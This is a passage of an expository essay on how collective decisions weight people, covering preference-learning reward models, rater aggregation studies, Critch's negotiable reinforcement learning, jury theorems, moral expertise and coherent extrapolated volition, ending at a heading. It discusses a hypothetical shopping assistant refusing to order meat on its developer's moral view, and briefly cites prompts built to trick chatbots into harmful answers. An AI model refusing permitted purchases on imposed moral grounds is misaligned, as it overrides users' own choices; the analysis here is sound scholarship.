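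If the procedure is repeated, the result sometimes no longer depends on starting with equal weights. Suppose a charity has one employee and one donor. The employee thinks staff should have 60% of the weight, and the donor thinks they should have 80%. If both answers count equally, staff get 70%. But if staff deserve 70% of the weight, perhaps the employee's answer to this question should count for 70% too. Staff then get 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%. Repeating the step with 66% gives 66.8%, and further rounds settle at two thirds. They would settle there even if the donor's answer had counted for 90% at the start.

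This works whenever everyone gives everyone at least some weight. It fails if each side wants all the weight for itself. If the employee proposes 100% for staff and the donor proposes 0%, equal starting weights give staff 50% in every round, and starting weights of 90 to 10 in the employee's favour give them 90%. So the assumption of equality at the higher level does little harm where people already respect one another's judgement, as they seem to have done in Pittsburgh, but it determines the outcome where they don't.

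A donor might also answer differently at each level. She can think that staff should have more say about where the bread goes, because they know the pantries, and still think that everyone should have an equal say in how that influence is divided. Knowing the pantries doesn't make anyone a better judge of how to share power, and the staff stand to gain or lose from the answer. On this view, equal weight at the higher level needs its own defence, such as the lack of any agreed reason to favour one participant over another.

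The heart survey suggests a way to reduce the need for unequal weights. If people judge only what a system should achieve, and a simulation works out how to achieve it, practical knowledge can go into the simulation instead of the votes. The charity's staff could have supplied the facts about drivers and opening hours, and then had the same say as a volunteer about how far to drive for a poorer neighbourhood. Their responsibility for making the policy work would still be a reason to give them more weight. The pantry's clients would also still have a claim to more weight because of their stakes, but voting on weights can't help people who aren't on the list.

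## A language model trained on many people's ratings

The food charity asked its participants how much weight each group should have. A developer who trains a language model on people's ratings also has to combine those ratings, but usually nobody discusses the weights. The weights depend on whom the developer recruits, how much work each person does, and a statistical formula.

### How ratings become a score

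The usual method has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better.
2. The developer pools thousands of these comparisons from many raters, generally without using the information about who made which choice.
3. Software fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. It looks for the scores that best predict the raters' choices. In the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer.
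4. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, while keeping it fairly close to the model it started from.

The formula treats all the choices as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user". Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, makes the same assumption and leads to the same results in their analysis.

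In the third step, every comparison counts once, so a rater's weight is proportional to the number of comparisons she supplies. Suppose one rater always prefers blunt answers and supplies 900 comparisons, while another always prefers gentle ones and supplies 100. The first rater has nine times the weight of the second, although nobody chose that ratio. Blunt answers win 90% of the comparisons, which gives them a lead of about 2.2 points. If each rater had supplied 500 comparisons, the lead would be zero.

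The developer could correct this by counting each of the second rater's comparisons nine times. The scores would then depend heavily on that rater's 100 choices, some of which may be mistakes. By a standard approximation, 1,000 comparisons weighted this way are about as informative as 360 with equal weights. The correction also requires a record of who made each choice, and it gives no weight to people who never rated an answer.

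### A Borda count nobody chose

Raters differ in ways the reward model's training data doesn't record, such as their income, their politics, or how they understood the instructions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these differences *hidden context* and prove that standard training combines raters' preferences as a Borda count does. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by how often, on average, each one is preferred to another.

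Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, and the other 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. An answer gets one point each time a rater ranks another answer below it.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from each of the 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from each of the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average points | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Score in the reward model | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Answer 2 gets the highest score, although 60% of raters put answer 1 first. The last row comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, with answer 1 set at zero. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters will choose answer 2 over answer 1, but only 40% do. No single set of scores can reproduce all three comparisons, and every rater's preference for answer 2 over answer 3 raises answer 2's score.

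Many people would accept this outcome, because 40% of raters rank answer 1 last and nobody ranks answer 2 last. If everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, the rule also treats raters alike. So standard training can be a reasonable form of equal weighting, even if the developer didn't intend it.

However, the winner also depends on which answers the developer has people compare. If answers 1 and 2 each come up more than twice as often as answer 3, the reward model ranks answer 1 first, even though no one's opinion has changed. An engineer who changes how the language model samples its answers may therefore change the result more than any rater can.

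Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a third of the 60% pretended to like answer 3 better than answer 2, answer 1 would win. Paid raters who see a few scattered prompts would find this hard to organise. A campaign group could do it more easily if the developer collected feedback from the public.

Like other rules based on rankings, the Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that using it is the same as averaging percentiles, so an answer that a rater likes better than 90% of the alternatives gets 0.9 from her. They add that ignoring strength of feeling can be a safeguard, since it could be dangerous to follow whoever has the most extreme preferences.

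The ranking still matches average utility if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent between answers, as ordinary carelessness might be. This condition is less plausible when some answers concern abortion and others punctuation, because opinions probably vary much more about abortion. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone. If 60 of 100 people prefer one answer to another, the data are the same whether the other 40 lose almost nothing or a great deal.

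### Feedback from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much it matters whose feedback a model learns from. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety filters, and some were offensive.

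Everyone rated five answers, so nobody gained weight by rating more. But counting each person once gave larger groups more weight. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), 54% of the participants were liberal or rather liberal and 19% were conservative or rather conservative, so liberals had nearly three times the weight of conservatives. Only 4% of the participants were over 60.

To compare groups, Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven fairly small models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

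| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences are modest compared with the 0.242 drop in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. In this study, who the raters were affected the model, but much less than whether it was trained on such ratings at all.

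A higher score also may not mean a better model for everyone. Two human experts agreed with 85% of GPT-4o-mini's scores on a sample of 50 answers, but the participants may have had a different standard. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may look for different things. A model trained on Black participants' feedback could suit them well and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini.

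Members of the same group also disagreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, toxicity ratings within the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Giving women half the weight, for example, ensures that their ratings count, but the model still may not reflect a given woman's view.

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement about the same answer, with about three raters per answer.

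| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage may come from more data, since keeping everything leaves about three times as many ratings as majority voting. Requiring agreement leaves only about 15% of the answers, which may explain why it did so badly. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per answer, probably because a strong objection can change an average. If two raters give an answer 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority's rating is 1, while the rounded average is 2.

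None of the five methods favours particular raters, so the differences between them don't come from unequal weights. Majority voting discards the third rater's objection even though her vote counts as much as anyone's.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views makes models safer. The experiment supports this for toxicity, but it doesn't show that raters were more satisfied. Someone who thinks people are too quick to call a joke toxic would be worse off with a larger reduction in toxicity. There is also a case for unequal weights here. The men were less likely than the women to find the same answers toxic, and some of them insulted women. If the people a remark targets have more at stake, an equal mix of men's and women's ratings may give women too little weight.

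### Five business stakeholders

Training can also change how a model weighs people who aren't raters. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared the base version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version that Meta then trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. He gave both versions eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, and had them rank five stakeholders by priority. He repeated each decision 50 times and varied the order of the stakeholders.

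| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

To measure balance, Park gave each stakeholder five points for first place, down to one for last, and divided by 15 so that the weights add up to 1. Distance from equal weighting is the sum of the absolute differences between each weight and 0.2. A model that gave the same ranking every time would have a distance of 0.40, so both versions are much closer to a fixed ranking than to equal treatment. After training, customers replace shareholders as the highest-ranked group on average, and shareholders rank almost exactly in the middle.

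Park's result doesn't show that Meta weighted its raters unequally. Even if every rater had the same weight, the model would put customers first if most raters liked answers that did so. There is no general reason to expect a model trained on equally weighted raters to give equal weight to the people its answers concern.

The result also doesn't show that the model should weigh the five stakeholders equally. Employees usually have more at stake than customers when a firm cuts jobs, and Park deliberately kept the cases too general for a balanced ranking to be the correct one. He tested only one small model in this experiment, and his comparison doesn't separate the effects of instruction training from those of preference training. The result is still good evidence that this kind of training can replace one set of priorities with another that is no more balanced.

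A company that wants different priorities may find them hard to restore. In a separate experiment, Park had models choose between a cautious option and a more profitable one, then added pressure such as the threat of bankruptcy. Of the cases where the model first chose the cautious option, the base version of Llama switched to the profitable one in 20 of 30 and the trained version in 5 of 57. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Some of this consistency is welcome, since several choices concerned physical safety, but it also means that whoever trains a model may make trade-offs that its users would have liked to make themselves.

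### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how well preference training serves the average user in the worst case. Their measure, *distortion*, is the highest average utility any model could have given users divided by the average utility the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means users get half the average utility that was possible. They assume that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, so any loss they find is not caused by some raters supplying more than others.

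In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose more consistently when they care more. Someone prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is her utility and β measures how closely her choices follow it. If β is 5, a person who gains 0.1 from her favourite answer picks it 62% of the time, and a person who gains 1 picks it 99% of the time. Comparisons therefore carry some information about stakes, because people with weak preferences partly cancel out their own votes. But a person with ten times as much at stake moves the result only about four times as far from an even split.

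This compression makes some loss unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2 in some cases. When β is 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so the trained model may deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility. When β is large, standard preference training has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, which is twice the minimum. If the developer requires the model to stay close to its starting point, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. It can also be unlimited, depending on how the developer chooses the pairs.

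Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than scoring each answer separately. But it is not better in every case. If the raters in the earlier example always choose the answer they like better, this method always gives answer 1, because 60% prefer it to each of the others. The other 40% then always get their last choice, and average utility may be well below what the Borda winner would give.

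The guarantee also assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. A rater who slightly prefers short answers might pick the shorter one every time, and her choices would look the same as those of someone with a lot at stake. Gölz and colleagues note that when people always choose their favourite, the worst-case loss grows with the number of possible answers. Their results therefore probably understate the loss when people have consistent preferences about things that matter little to them.

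Distortion thus measures how far the result of counting votes equally can fall short of the result of weighting utilities equally. It does not measure how that loss is distributed among people, which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines for groups of users.

### What the repairs give up

*Max-min training*, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies maximin to groups. The developer fits a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise whichever group's score is lowest. This protects minorities that standard training might ignore, but, like maximin in the office, it can make most people worse off to help a few.

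It also has to compare scores between groups, but the data don't supply a common scale. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged, but could make another group look worst off. The gaps between scores are also misleading. If a group splits 95 to 5 over two answers, the winner leads by 2.9 points, but if it splits 60 to 40, the lead is only 0.4. A divided group may therefore seem to have little at stake even when its members feel strongly. The developer has to choose a zero point and a scale for each group, and those choices can determine which group the training helps.

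Training separate models for separate groups avoids choosing one answer for everyone, but narrower groups leave less data for each model. Ali and colleagues had 46 participants over 60. If conservatives were as common among them as in the whole sample, only about nine of them would be conservatives. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people this finely can create artificial differences because the samples are small, and they recommend using demographic labels to check a model rather than to assume what a group's members think. Separate models also don't help when an answer affects people outside the group, since a group's model might satisfy its users by insulting their neighbours.

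Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that the developer can see where raters may disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and the other half rewarded avoiding harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

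This caution works well when the objection is that an answer helps someone do harm. But it gives a lot of power to whoever objects most strongly, whatever the reason. If a few raters thought any mention of evolution was wicked, the same rule would give low scores to biology lessons.

Some researchers want models to represent disagreement instead of resolving it. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims: describing a range of views, following a perspective that the user specifies, and giving each answer as often as people do. In the example with three answers, a model with the third aim would give answer 1 to 60% of users and answer 2 to 40%. Like random dictatorship, this gives each rater's favourite an equal chance, but the answer a user gets depends on luck. Describing a range of views suits a question about a moral controversy but doesn't help a model decide whether to carry out a request.

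Research on these aims is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, 29 of which clearly stated both what the model should do and whose preferences it should reflect. Some of the 29 had several aims or groups, so they counted as 38 entries: 18 on matching people's answers, 16 on following a perspective and only four on covering a range of views. None of the four checked coverage for particular countries or subgroups.

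An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list 18 unsolved problems in the wider field of learned decision rules, including how to audit such rules and protect them from manipulation. They argue that developers already choose a voting rule, knowingly or not, when they choose what training should optimise. A developer who wants equal weighting would therefore have to check for it after training.

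### Would equal weights have helped?

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for students applying to American universities. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a scheme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other information, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The well-off customers have a little less to read, but poorer students may lose their chance to pay for university.

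To test whether unequal weights cause the problem, suppose that 80% of customers are well off and that each supplies three times as many comparisons as a poorer customer. Suppose also that 60% of all applicants are well off, and that reading about the grant is worth 10 to a poorer student and -1 to anyone else.

| What counts equally | Share of weight against the grant | Does the chatbot mention it? |
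|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 92% | No |
| Each customer | 80% | No |
| Each applicant in the country | 60% | No |
| Each unit of utility | 13% | Yes |

Evening out the workload and recruiting a representative sample bring people's weights much closer to equal, but the grant still loses. The remaining failure comes from giving everyone an equal vote when poorer students have far more at stake. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so this failure isn't specific to the Borda count. If only 45% of applicants were well off, a representative sample would have been enough, and the whole failure would have come from recruitment.

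Developers can therefore find out which problem they have by first correcting for an unrepresentative sample and for differences in how many comparisons each person made. These corrections are worth making anyway, because having more free time is seldom a good reason for someone to have more say. If a group with much at stake still loses out, its members need more weight, a guarantee or a different kind of answer.

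The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to ask each student whether she needs help with the cost. Her income is then no longer hidden from it, and it can tell her about the grant without bothering anyone else. This doesn't work when people object to what the model does for others. If half of the raters think a chatbot shouldn't write jokes about religion for anyone, asking the user whether she wants one doesn't answer their objection.

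## One machine, two owners who expect different things

Raters who disagree about an answer may want different things or expect the answer to have different effects. Most of the rules discussed so far combine people's wishes and treat the facts as settled. The AI researcher Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what a shared machine should do when its two owners differ in both their goals and their beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, described the implications for contracts, treaties and jointly owned AI systems.

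In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot together, and it will soon have to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they tell the robot to split the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

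A robot that gives its owners fixed weights can't carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Otherwise it gives the whole cake to the same person, whatever colour it is. To do what both owners want, it has to change the weights when it sees the cake's colour.

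### How the weights move

A policy is a complete plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by her own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine always chooses the action with the highest value of

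w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

Here P₁ is the probability the first owner's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁ is the utility she would expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the corresponding values for the second owner. The machine therefore judges each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs. If Alice thinks a short cut will save time and Bob thinks it will be flooded, the machine uses Alice's forecast to estimate its value to her and Bob's to estimate its value to him. It also shifts weight towards whoever predicted its observations better.

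Suppose the owners start with equal weights and the machine then observes something to which they had given different probabilities:

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to the observation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product of the two | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| New weight, after rescaling to a total of 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A second observation with the same probabilities would make the weights 0.9 and 0.1. If the first observation had gone the other way, the owners would have given it probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, and the weights would have become 0.125 and 0.875.

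If the machine can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the utilities the two owners expect at the start. Each owner's expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe, with her utility in each case multiplied by the probability she gives that case. The machine therefore weights her utility in a particular case by her starting weight times that probability. If the owners share the same beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. This gives the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes shared beliefs.

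### Why both owners would sign

Each owner expects to gain influence, though they can't both be right. The first thinks her weight has a 90% chance of rising to 0.75 and a 10% chance of falling to 0.125, for an average of about 0.69. The second thinks his weight has a 70% chance of rising to 0.875 and a 30% chance of falling to 0.25, which also averages about 0.69.

The colour of the cake matters to the robot for the same reason that the answer to a bet matters to whoever holds the money. Critch and Russell imagine Alice and Bob betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither needs the year for any other purpose, but the person holding the money must know the year to pay the winner.

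Equal starting weights don't guarantee that both owners will want to sign. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.6. With equal starting weights, the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Alice then expects only 18, so she would do better to insist on an even split, which would give each of them 20. If Alice instead started with a weight of 4/7 and the robot gave her the whole of a red cake a quarter of the time, she would expect 20.25 and Bob 21. Critch accepts that his theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. A policy that ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, so equal starting weights need a separate argument.

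The rule also gives people a reason to lie about their beliefs. If Alice thinks the cake is red with probability 0.9 and Bob with probability 0.3, the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, and Bob expects 21. If Bob claims a probability of 0.5 instead, the weights after seeing red are about 0.64 for Alice and 0.36 for him, so the robot splits a red cake but still gives him all of a green one. By his real beliefs he now expects 27, while Alice's expectation drops from 27 to 18. Critch lists such incentives among the problems a practical scheme would have to solve.

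### Whether the loser has a complaint

Suppose the cake is red and Bob gets nothing. He knew the policy and Alice's beliefs when he agreed, and he would have kept the whole cake if it had been green. He is like someone who has lost a fair bet and usually can't ask for the money back.

His complaint is stronger if he knew less than Alice. The theorem assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change their mind in response, which is seldom true of people. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch described a podcast guest who agrees to use a recording program because he trusts it, while the host knows it violates people's privacy. The guest cooperates only because he is mistaken. Critch said his result reveals a trade-off between getting people to cooperate and treating them fairly, and that he doesn't see it as a guide to how people should share a machine. He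 would like owners to share information first. He also pointed out that people's beliefs depend on their culture and education, so a person may lose influence because she went to a worse school.

The size of the loss matters too. Suppose the machine makes ten observations and nine turn out as the first owner expected. With the probabilities in the table, the second owner's weight falls to about 1/2,800, and the machine serves only the first owner from then on. That is tolerable when the stake is a cake, but much worse when two countries share a powerful machine and one loses all say over it, especially for citizens who never agreed to the bet.

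The agreement itself is also odd. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while a split would produce 40. The bet is better than a split for Alice only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single estimate could make it better for both. Mongin (2005), in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle*, argued that an outside observer has no obligation to respect agreement of this kind, in which people want the same thing for conflicting reasons, though he did not conclude that the observer should prefer the opposite. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility results about combining people's preferences under uncertainty to the same source, since differences in taste and belief can cancel out.

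Alice and Bob can reply that they don't need an observer's permission to bet a cake. This seems right for two well-informed adults, but less so for officials who share a machine on behalf of millions. But Critch and Russell worry that countries that can't agree on a shared system will race to build separate ones, with less time to make them safe. Even for officials, a bet that looks unfair afterwards could be worth accepting if it prevents such a race.

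Giving more weight to the owner whose predictions prove more accurate works only if the other owner stays in the arrangement. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell simulated an agent that did this on a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would fail because of ice. In a world without ice, the agent set off towards goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the second owner's weight, relative to the first's, by 0.8, so after eight it was about a sixth of its original value. By the second owner's estimate, his prospects stayed good until the agent turned and then fell sharply, which is when he would be tempted to pull out. In a world with ice, the first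 move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so her weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover.

A peer reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer outcome. One fairer arrangement would set a minimum weight for each owner. If neither weight could fall below 0.35, the robot would always split the cake. Alice and Bob would each expect 7 units less than they did from the bet, but neither could end up with nothing.

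### Weights for better judges

The machine adjusts the weight it gives each owner's goals according to that owner's predictions. If Bob is a vegetarian and Alice isn't, his wishes about meat count for less after he gets the colour of a cake wrong. Critch notes that the weights can be read as probabilities that one owner is right about both the world and what ought to be done, but that many people would say this confuses facts with values. If Bob's lower weight is legitimate, it is because he agreed to the policy. The lower weight isn't evidence that he is a poor judge of ethics.

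Another proposal gives more weight to better judges whether or not anyone has agreed to a bet. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority in a large group of independent, equally competent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter does better than chance. But if each voter is right 60% of the time, the group needs about forty people for its majority to be right 90% of the time.

One good judge may therefore be right more often than a group whose votes count equally. In the earlier example of three voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a majority vote with equal weights is right 79.2% of the time (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36), while the first voter alone is right 90% of the time.

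The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, mistakes in either direction are equally bad and voters judge independently, a person with accuracy p should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. The factors from independent votes multiply together, so their logarithms can be added as weights.

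| Accuracy | Effect on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | × 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 50% | × 1 | 0 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | × 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 |

Two people with a weight of 0.41 each can't outvote one with a weight of 2.20, so she decides every question and the group is right 90% of the time. Overruling her would take six people who are each right 60% of the time and all agree. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of what he recommends is right 60% of the time.

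All this depends on knowing who the good judge is. If the group knows only that one of the three has an accuracy of 0.9 and follows someone at random, it will be right 70% of the time, nine points less than with equal votes. Doubt about the supposed expert's accuracy can also favor equal votes. If she is equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.4, the group will be right 65% of the time by following her and 67.2% with equal votes. She should decide alone only if her expected accuracy is above about 69%.

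### Who certifies moral accuracy

People can measure a weather forecaster's accuracy by comparing her forecasts with the weather, but no similar record exists for someone who judges whether it is wrong to eat animals. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty about such judgments. There may be no facts about what one ought to do. If there are, they may depend on the frame of reference, and we may have no reliable way to discover them. If there is no fact, p has no meaning and the formula cannot be applied. If there is a fact but nobody can check it, p has a value that nobody knows.

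Statisticians can sometimes estimate how accurate judges are without knowing the right answers. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the first will agree with each of the others on 58% of yes-or-no questions, and the other two will agree with each other on 52%. Statisticians can work backwards from these rates to the three accuracies if they assume that the judges mostly do better than chance. But people often share their moral errors with those who brought them up. Two people from the same church may agree on 95% of questions because they learned the same answers, and the method would produce high accuracy estimates for both.

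A consistency test is more trustworthy but shows less. If someone gives opposite answers to 40% of questions when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at most 80% of all their answers can be right. The test can therefore identify some poor judges without assuming which moral views are correct. Passing it doesn't show that someone is a good judge, because a fanatic can also be consistent.

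### The case for moral experts

Some people seem better equipped than others to think about moral questions, even if we have no way to measure moral accuracy. Someone who has studied medical ethics for twenty years knows the standard arguments about assisted dying, how hospitals handle it, and the mistakes beginners make. She has also had more time to think than a voter who gives the question five minutes. We expect this kind of practice to help in other subjects, so anyone who thinks it is useless in ethics needs to explain why.

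The usual reply is that the experts disagree too, which limits how accurate they can be. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half must be wrong, so their average accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip's. If they split 70 to 30, their average accuracy is either 70% or 30%, depending on which side is right. Disagreement also lets the people who appoint the experts choose the answer, by picking ethicists from one school and not another.

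Experts can be useful even when they disagree. Doctors disagree about the hardest cases but are still much better than their patients at judging the easy ones. Ethicists who can't agree on whether eating meat is wrong may agree that a particular argument about it fails, or that a proposed rule would have consequences its supporters haven't noticed. This supports giving them a large role in checking arguments, but it is a weak reason to give their votes more weight on disputed questions.

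### What is left of the case for asking everyone

Steingrüber and Baum compare leaving an AI system's rules to experts with letting the people it affects decide. They think arguments from the public's competence are incomplete at best. Real voters rarely meet the conditions of the jury theorem, and anyone relying on a weaker version would have to show that its conditions hold for decisions about AI. Defenders of expert rule can use the theorem too, since a majority of three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time would be right 97.2% of the time. The argument also depends on moral questions having correct answers, but doubt about this is one of the main reasons for consulting the public.

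The public may know better than experts what is good for its own members, since experts have biases and may overlook the needs of people unlike themselves. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, so defenders of democracy have to show that the public would do better than experts, at least in the case at hand. Even if they succeed, the argument covers only questions about the voters' own good, which excludes prison sentences when none of the voters expects to go to prison.

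The justification they find most promising concerns coercion. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. The developer is imposing a moral view on users who may reject it, and can't defend this by proving the view correct. If everyone affected had a say in the rule, the imposition might be legitimate. This reason for asking everyone holds even if the public is no wiser than the developer.

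Steingrüber and Baum point out that the assistant doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another one or walk to the butcher. The coercion argument therefore becomes stronger as one assistant becomes the standard way to shop, and an expert-led developer could answer it by ensuring that users have alternatives. A fair vote also rests on moral assumptions, such as the equality of voters, which some of the people affected may reject. If the group instead adopts only what everyone accepts, it may agree on too little to regulate the assistant. The coercion argument supports giving everyone a say, but it needs a further premise about equality to show that each say must have the same weight.

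Experts could also try to justify their rules without claiming to know the moral truth. One method, which the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend, assigns a probability to each moral theory and picks the action with the highest expected value across them. If there is a 30% chance that killing an animal is a loss of 100 and a 70% chance that it doesn't matter, an order of meat that is worth 5 to the customer has an expected value of −25. This method weights theories instead of people, so it makes no difference how many people hold each view. But somebody has to estimate the 30% and the 100, and if ten people who share the assistant have ten different estimates, they again have to decide how much weight each person's estimate should get.

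Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining the two approaches and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable. They divide the work into identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a rule. The public could list the reasons and experts could add any it missed, which requires much less trust in the experts than letting them decide how much each reason counts.

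## Extrapolating the wishes of every living person with equal weight

Nobody can certify who judges moral questions well, but most people know what would improve their own judgement, such as more facts or more time to think. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very capable AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...".

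A person's *volition*, in this sense, is what she would choose with better information and more reflection. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, a helper who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help him by handing him box A. The AI would model how each living person's wishes would change with better information, more reflection and contact with other people, and would act only where the resulting wishes agree. Nearly everyone would presumably want the AI to keep them alive, but they wouldn't agree on pizza toppings, so the AI would protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

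Yudkowsky intends the result as a starting point. The AI would replace itself with a constitution, or shut down, if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article on the proposal, warns that it is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI. A project might agree on it as the goal for a second AI, after a more limited one had removed the immediate danger.

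### Strong wishes and weak ones

The proposal gives everyone equal weight but doesn't decide by majority vote. Yudkowsky expects that a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused wish of 60%. If strengths add up, the two sides balance when each member of the smaller group cares six times as much. Adding strengths, like summing utilities, requires a common scale for comparing people, which the paper doesn't give.

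Yudkowsky would also have the AI require wide agreement before steering humanity towards one particular future, but much less before ruling one out. If our far wiser selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the paper he has doubts about building such rules in from the start, because if every change requires compromise, people may never be able to replace compromise with something better.

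### Why everyone gets the same weight

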